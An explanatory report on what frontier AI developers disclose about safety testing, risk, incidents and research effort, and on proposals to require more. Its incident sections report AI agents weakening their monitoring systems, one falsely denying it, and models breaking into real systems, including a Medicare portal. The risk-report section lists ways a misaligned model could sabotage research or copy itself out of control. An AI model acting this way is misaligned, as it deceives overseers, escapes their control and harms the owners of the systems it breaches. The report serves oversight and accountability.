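# What AI companies disclose about their safety research and expected timelines, and proposals to require more

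## What outsiders ask AI companies to disclose, and to whom

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, though some laws define the term more narrowly. They publish a good deal about the models they sell. They also decide most of what outsiders learn about the rest of their work, including how dangerous a model looked in testing and how soon they expect to have a much stronger one. Researchers, former employees, legislators and some of the companies themselves have proposed that developers disclose more, and a few governments now require some of this disclosure. The proposals differ in what developers would disclose and to whom. These two questions need separate answers because information that a regulator can safely hold may be very useful to a competitor.

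### Why the companies know more than anyone else

AI companies have new models before customers can use them, and some models are never released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and readers cannot tell from "far more powerful" how large the gap is. One public sign of the gap is that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

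The developer also holds the test results for these models, the logs of what they did on its own computers, its research plans and its estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies had a great deal of non-public information about the limits of their systems and safeguards, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. California and the European Union have since imposed some disclosure duties. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, still lists limited access to information about how developers test and monitor AI systems among the main difficulties policymakers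 face.

Much of what outsiders cannot see concerns internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before or without public release. Earlier writers counted only systems that a company keeps for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests, even if customers can use the same model. This definition seems better for disclosure, because a model that edits its successor's training code can do as much damage there whether or not it is also on sale.

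That kind of work is an example of AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. Taken far enough, it could become recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Capabilities might then rise quickly inside a company without a product launch to alert outsiders. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, which tests AI models and investigates their developers, described this worry in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A company with a large enough lead, she said, could sell products slightly better than its rivals' and keep its best system for its own research.

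### Five kinds of information

Outsiders ask AI companies to disclose the content of their safety research, the resources devoted to it, the results of risk assessments, reports of things that went wrong, and expectations about future capability. A company can disclose one of these in detail and say nothing about the others.

Safety research is work aimed at making AI systems behave as intended, understanding them, or preventing severe harm from them, though people disagree about what counts. Other AI companies may be the readers who need the most detail about it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that a developer needs enough detail about a rival's method to try it on its own systems. Sharing this privately is legally and socially awkward, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Cotra often talks to company researchers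 who read rivals' papers and reports for this purpose, and she finds that the documents are seldom detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

Published research reveals little about how much effort a company puts into safety. A company could release dozens of good papers while giving its safety teams very little of its computing power, and another could spend heavily on safety and publish nothing. Outsiders therefore ask separately for figures on staff, money and computing power. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people. Part of the aim is to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities more than it speeds up safety.

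A common problem with risk assessments is that companies publish test scores that do not support their verdicts. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a 2025 article on AI policy, gives the example of OpenAI's published tests of whether its model o1-preview could help someone make a biological weapon. An independent analyst praised OpenAI for sharing the tests, but could not tell from multiple-choice questions whether the model met the company's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

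Incident reports cover security breaches, accidents and cases where a model acted against its developer's wishes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she wants to know whether a model in everyday use inside a company has ever lied about something important and covered up the logs. She conceded that such a report would be very embarrassing. A third party could pool the incidents and publish only industry totals, but there are so few frontier developers that readers would probably guess which company an incident came from.

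The other four kinds of information are mostly records, but expectations about future capability are beliefs, and a company can sincerely hold one that turns out to be wrong. Outsiders still want to know them because preparation takes time. A government that learns in March that a developer expects AI to outperform its own researchers by December has nine months to prepare. Some of the evidence behind such forecasts is already measurable. Cotra would like to see what fraction of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI systems, with little human involvement. A rising fraction would indicate how capable the systems are and how much authority the company has given them. She said companies are warier of disclosing the pace of their algorithmic discoveries, because a fast pace encourages imitation and a slow one disappoints investors.

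### Four recipients

AI companies could disclose information to the public, governments, other developers, and vetted investigators, meaning independent organisations that test models or examine internal evidence, usually under an agreement with the company. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is an early and fairly detailed proposal for who should get what information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were employees, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry.

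Kolt and colleagues propose that companies report details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, its training data and upcoming training runs, only to governments. Companies would share evidence of risks and harms, along with descriptions of safeguards, with governments, independent experts in universities and civil society, and other developers that contribute reports of their own. This last condition, which Kolt and colleagues call reciprocity, would prevent a company from benefiting from its competitors' reports without sharing its own.

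Kolt and colleagues give the example of a safety incident report, which would describe the hazardous use that the company observed and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. If a user got a model to write working malware, another developer would need to know how the user did it, so that it could look for the same weakness in its own models, but it would have no safety reason to know how the first company built the model. A government agency may want both kinds of information, to judge whether the next model from a different company will have the same ability. Kolt and colleagues do not include the public among their recipients. Disclosure to the public is harder because a full account of the user's method would help anyone who wanted to repeat it, but citizens could still learn that the incident happened, how serious it was and what the company changed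 afterwards.

Sorting facts in this way is harder than the example suggests. Kolt and colleagues drew up specimen lists for cybersecurity and biology, and these are some of their entries for biology:

| Information about a model | Governments | Participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology-related data used in training | Yes | No | No |
| Intended users and plan for release | Yes | No | No |
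| Results of tests for help with making a dangerous pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions to include or leave out hazardous biology papers in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Competitors would not see the list of training data, but they might be told which hazardous papers the company left out, and could infer part of the list from that. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap significantly and do not define them precisely. They say governments would need the security to protect the information, the skill to understand it, the authority to act on it and enough independence to act impartially. A company might tell some agencies about a dangerous capability and not others. They also warn that a legal duty to reveal test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

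Charnock and colleagues propose a similar division for internal deployments, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. Cotra is sceptical of relying on governments. She argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that an office of ten or even fifty people would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly enough and then to make anyone listen. She compared an alarm about runaway AI progress to the alarm about COVID, which required a society-wide conversation, and she wants prominent sceptics to be able to look at the data and change their minds in public. She calls the underlying principle evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a judgement about risk so that readers can reach their own.

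In a case from November 2026, investigators saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave them extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The data included a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. The public therefore learned what METR thought but has to take much of the reasoning on trust, because anything published for citizens and scientists also reaches rival companies. Redactions are sometimes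 less extensive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### The recurring demands and the existing documents

Public campaigns have focused on a shorter list of demands. When Transformer surveyed the arguments in 2025, Google had recently released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information on its safety tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 with no safety document. Experts disagreed about what transparency should involve, but three demands recurred. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who made their own proposals in 2024, were among those pressing for more openness.

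Campaigners ask companies for concrete information on capabilities, such as benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted companies to release this information sooner after discovery, so that the public has more time to prepare. Campaigners also ask for projections of risk over the coming months and years, a description of what the company is doing to understand and limit that risk, and protection for whistleblowers. They do not ask for staff numbers, budgets or computing power, although a description of safety measures gives little idea of their scale without these figures.

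Whistleblower protection makes it more likely that somebody will expose a false disclosure, which matters when companies, in Wildeford's words, "both do the homework and grade the homework". *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained that ordinary protections were insufficient because they covered reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. It asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. Anthropic has proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own safety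 framework. This would be a partial remedy, because existing whistleblower laws would then protect an employee who reported the lie.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea in 2023 and that a company piloted the first framework that September. Typically, the developer commits to tightening security and monitoring use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies publish it with the model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. A risk report is a company's periodic assessment of the risks from its models and practices as a whole, including models that only its own staff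 use. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that these reports include past incidents, interviews with employees about risk and future capabilities, and cases where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger.

### Specific, timely, comparable, checkable

A company can publish all of these documents without telling outsiders much. How useful a disclosure is depends on whether it is specific, timely, comparable between companies and checkable.

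A specific disclosure makes a claim that could turn out to be false. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, which is worth knowing but hard to act on. Charnock and colleagues would instead ask what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Cotra similarly considers safety claims in general too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

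Timeliness means the information arrives while somebody can still act on it. A report released with a product is late if the company has already spent months using the model to build the next one. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

Companies are hard to compare because they attach different consequences to the same risk rating. In the safety framework versions listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI must apply security controls and safeguards to a model rated "High", while Meta does not release a model with that rating. Benchmark scores are much easier to compare, and companies do not consider them sensitive. But models soon reach the top of each benchmark, and Cotra doubts that scores alone would ever lead anyone to sound an alarm.

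A claim is checkable if someone outside the company can find out whether it is true by repeating a test or examining the evidence. As of early 2026, there were no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. Nobody can check a forecast on the day a company makes it, but outsiders can later compare it with what happens if the company has given a date and defined the capability it expects.

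## Safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and incident reports

Frontier developers describe the dangers of their models mainly in safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and incident reports, all written by their own staff. Anthropic has published all four kinds in 2026, and a reader can use them together to follow a single model most of the way from its test results to its release.

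### Safety frameworks

A company writes its safety framework before it knows what its next model will be able to do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the original idea as an if-then commitment settled in advance. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, subject to disclosure laws. Frameworks seldom need much redaction because they contain rules rather than results.

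Anthropic adopted the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a system card, this version puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. It still has thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

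Another threshold concerns AI research automation. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and whether the model is close to substituting for its researchers, especially senior ones.

Outsiders can read a framework to learn what a company has promised, and compare versions to see which promises it has dropped. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 and research thresholds between its February and August risk reports. Mowshowitz finds the new research wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries more about CB-2, which now covers only models that replace scarce experts and ignores any other route to a new weapon. He also expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any of its rivals would move the threshold or find a reason to disregard it. He expects they would also act on an obviously dangerous model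 that had crossed no threshold. If he is right, a framework shows fairly well what worries a company but doesn't reliably predict what it will do in a close case.

### A system card, from test to release

Companies publish a system card when they release a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and replaced them with version 5.2 on November 9. In each version, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

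Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, alignment, the model's welfare and its general abilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. For CB-1 it used automated tests and had fixed in advance the score that it would consider notable:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Notable level |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
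| Planning how to acquire a pathogen, task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades the screening of gene-synthesis companies | 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 by at least one method |

Anthropic has little faith in the DNA test because its automatic scoring can pass designs that would not produce a working virus and fail approaches that might be valid. It plans to drop the test. From the other results, Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold, and it treated the model as if it had. Readers can follow each step from the test scores to the threshold to the safeguards Anthropic applied under its framework: real-time conversation filters, controls on who gets exemptions, a bounty for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

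The reasoning behind the CB-2 decision is much harder to follow. Anthropic asked experts to try to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating for this model was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

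The results of a separate exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams, each pairing biologists with specialists in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop fungus. Two teams included plant pathologists and three had only general microbiologists. The teams with plant pathologists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with its partner in the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

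That is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model fell short of the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The decision is defensible, since protecting a crop is a different problem from building a weapon, and a plant pathologist is not necessarily one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic still restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities, as it had for the previous Mythos. The restriction did not depend on the model meeting the threshold, so a reader who knew only the framework and the scores could not have predicted it.

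In November, the card for version 5.2 reported results from a similar exercise with two scenarios, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent Claude model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz writes that the company gathers a great deal of data "and then we vibe", and he asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He agrees with the decision itself, though not with the parallel one on automated research.

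The score that would have led to a different answer is missing, and so is an account of the release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, had a section on how the company decided about release. The table of contents of the 5.1 card lists no such section. Anthropic does write that outside testers contribute to its launch decisions, which leaves open whether a tester has ever delayed a launch. Omissions like these are harder to notice than redactions, because readers can see where text has been blacked out.

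An outsider can reasonably believe from a system card that the company ran certain tests, got certain scores, and knows some of its tests are poor. The card gives much weaker grounds for accepting the company's final conclusion.

### How Anthropic built its August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models and actions as of July 15.

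Anthropic described two internal models in the report and said it had no plans to release the stronger one, which it named Model 2. By Mowshowitz's account, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5, the best released model at the time, scored 50.3 percent. The public would probably not have heard of Model 2 if Anthropic published only system cards. The company was also less sure of its judgement on automated research than in earlier reports. Its reason, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), was that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

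Anthropic organised the report by threat: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each, it describes how the harm could happen, which models are relevant, what they can do, what protections exist and how much risk remains. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats.

The part on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document setting out how Claude should behave). The company then lists eight ways a misaligned model could lead to a catastrophe. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code, poison its successors' training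 data, or copy itself out of the company's control.

Next comes the argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. The total risk is the sum over these kinds:

$$R = \sum_i p_i \times h_i \times u_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment exists, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that the company's protections would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz points out that this is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the terms. The eight numbered claims that follow carry the argument, and they are in words such as "unlikely" and "low". Anthropic claims that:

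1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without leaving a trace or disguising their actions.
2. The harm to expect from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe unknown misalignment that shows up widely is very unlikely.
4. The harm to expect from severe unknown misalignment in narrow circumstances is low, with less confidence than claim 3.
5. Protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4.
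6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. The list of threats is good enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Taken together the claims would make the risk very low. Anthropic rated it "low", one step worse, to allow for uncertainty.

Laying out the argument as numbered claims lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz doubts claim 6 because, if widespread misalignment escaped every test, Anthropic would have badly misunderstood its models, and its protections depend on that same understanding. He also rejects claim 7, because a company that prepares for eight dangers it foresaw learns little about how it would cope with an unforeseen one.

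The argument depends mostly on claim 1, and Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. The evidence for it comes largely from tests, in which a model that could hide its abilities might do so. Within weeks, there was some reason to doubt the claim. In the September card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company maintained that this did not raise the risk above the August rating.

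Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" in the model's system card on July 24, and "low" in the risk report three weeks later. The company attributed the change to incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during testing, rather than to a planned evaluation.

The most convincing part of the August report is its admissions, which Anthropic could have kept to itself and had little reason to invent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these exchanges over eleven months, and judges this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating. Anthropic also reported that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of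 risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one, though he cautioned that Anthropic might have left out the worst.

The public reads a redacted version. For example, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix of its February *Risk Report* (2026). Outside reviewers sometimes see more. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, may commission its own external review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report.

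Outsiders can check the reasoning in a risk report but must take most of the measurements on trust, and that reasoning has not always been sound. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR later found that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

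### Late and missing documents, and practice at other companies

In 2023 the leading American AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer questioned whether Google and OpenAI had kept that promise in 2025, when Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google described its model as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model. Some people also argued that the promise never required a report on the day of release. All of these defences are about when a report is required. A company that decides for itself which models are significant and what counts as a release can keep its promise and still leave the public unsure for weeks whether it has tested a model.

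Companies then began publishing these documents more promptly. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November with a model card (its name for a system card) and a separate report on the tests that its safety framework requires. Laws have since made some of this reporting compulsory.

The documents still commit companies to different things. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" level, above "High", at which a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI added a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, so the process now covers internal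 deployment.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for each type of danger, and the company assesses a model more closely when it nears one. Meta's February 2025 framework is stricter as written, because the company would hold back models rated "high" and also stop developing any rated "critical". xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August, along with a risk framework. The framework set an unusually definite rule that a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models assert things they believe to be false. Anyone can check whether a model meets this rule, but one that lied in 40% of its answers would pass.

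The Chinese company DeepSeek had not published a safety framework as of late 2025. However, the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, eight months after the model's release, added safety tests. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so outsiders can test them for dangerous capabilities, which partly makes up for a system card with little detail. But outsiders can't learn how the company uses its unreleased models this way.

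### Incident reports

Incident reports depend on someone noticing that something went wrong and the company deciding to publish it, rather than on a launch or a set date. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later the company described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

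The most consequential delay was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June and nobody told the government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An incident report needs to give the dates of both the breach and its discovery for readers to tell how long the company took to notice the breach and how long it then took to tell anyone.

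Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reviews three similar incidents, which the company had reported on July 30. Anthropic had turned off its models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a faulty setup at an outside test provider let the models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real systems. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

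According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest of the three incidents reported in July happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's failure led to an outside investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might still have reported no incidents for the spring.

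Smaller incidents appear in other documents. In the September system card, Anthropic noted that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, and rated the incident low in severity. Companies report deliberate misuse by customers separately. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents a selection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

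It is tempting to read these totals as a measure of how safe each company is, but a count of published incidents is the product of four quantities:

*published incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share noticed × share published*

Ranking companies by how many incidents they publish can penalize those that look harder. The count depends on incidents per run, the number of runs, the share of runs examined and the share of discovered incidents published. Only the first reflects how the models behave, and readers rarely know any of the others. Suppose one company runs a million agent sessions, examines all of them and publishes the 19 incidents it finds. A second company runs ten million sessions, examines one in a hundred and publishes both of the incidents it finds. The second company looks much safer, but it found 20 incidents per million sessions examined, compared with 19 at the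 first. If the sessions it skipped were like those it examined, it had about 200 incidents in total.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, records the publication of the August risk report. A company that publishes nothing about its risks avoids that sort of entry. Publication delays also distort trends. Most of the cases OpenAI had published by October dated from May or June, so the late summer might look calmer only because its incidents had not been published yet.

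Readers can roughly estimate a rate when a company also publishes how many runs it examined. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.01 percent of the model outputs it monitored inside the company involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or permission checks. That could still be nearly 100 in every million, and it excludes any attempts the monitoring missed. For the July break-ins, Mowshowitz cites 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended internet access. Three of them, or about one in 47,000, ended in a hack. The models in those runs were working on hacking exercises with their safeguards off, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary customers.

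## How much safety research is done: papers, staff, money and computing power

System cards and risk reports give more information about the dangers a company has found than about how much work it does to prevent them. Outsiders can try to measure that work by counting published papers or by estimating staff, spending and computing power. No frontier developer appears to publish regular figures for the last three, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists and former employees.

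### Published papers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an early count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and wrote a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept papers that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. That left 80, and they put each one in the category that fitted it best:

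| Research area | Papers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | Prevent failures on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities |
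| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power |
| Honest AI | 3 | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | Build systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | Make a model worse at certain dangerous tasks |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Create simple examples of deception and similar behaviour, to test remedies on |
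| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned |

Human feedback and interpretability account for more than 60% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues also assessed how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. They concluded that companies had little reason to do more work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and that these areas might progress slowly without outside funding.

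Most of the categories are so small that a single mistake matters. The first version wrongly excluded some papers because of an error in the researchers' code, which they corrected in September 2024. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post sharing the mapping on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy said he had looked through the entries for a familiar field and assumed all the data was "fairly noisy".

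*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) was a larger count, covering five companies (adding Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss and colleagues took papers on generative AI from a research database, added those on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and used an OpenAI model to pick out the ones about safety and reliability. The model picked 1,178 of 9,439 papers, including 383 from companies. After adjusting for co-authors at other institutions, they put the share of papers about safety and reliability at 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

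Strauss and colleagues found many more company papers than Delaney and colleagues, partly because they used a broader definition, which includes harms from products already in use. Under this definition, they thought the companies were neglecting important subjects. Only about 4% of all the company papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, and just six were about behavioural problems such as flattery or persuasion. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed any that used different words. The disagreement between the two studies is about more than method, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out much of the work that Strauss and colleagues most want companies to do.

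Paper counts and citation counts are both poor ways to rank companies. In the 2025 data, Google DeepMind had 969 papers on generative AI of all kinds, while OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic had 62. The average OpenAI paper had 278 citations, compared with 72 for Google DeepMind, even though the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations.

The most recent of these counts, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), measures change over time. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a Google model to classify each by title as safety work or not. OpenAI's safety share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly and Anthropic's was clearly falling. But a company's share can fall while it does more safety research. If 20 of its 25 posts are about safety one year and 30 of 60 the next, its share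 drops from 80% to 50%. The author suggests that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal, and warns that a front-page blog post and an entry in a paper index are not equivalent.

### How publication policy distorts the counts

A company that publishes less will appear to do less research. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies keep safety research private. A method that makes models safer may also make them more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Publishing details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Sometimes researchers just don't want to write a paper.

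These reasons affect some subjects more than others. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while some robustness research would show attackers how to get past a company's defences. Interpretability's large share of the 80 papers may therefore partly reflect what companies are willing to release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back research, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

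Some of the research Google DeepMind held back bears directly on safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company sometimes blocked papers on other AI systems' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile. Google DeepMind responded that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

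Later counts will include papers delayed by an embargo but will never include blocked ones. If reviewers mostly block embarrassing results, the published papers will make the company's models look safer than its own researchers know them to be.

Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons and that it has shifted from pure research towards its Gemini products. Outsiders can't tell from publications alone whether its researchers did less safety work or published less of it.

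### Staff, and what counts as safety research

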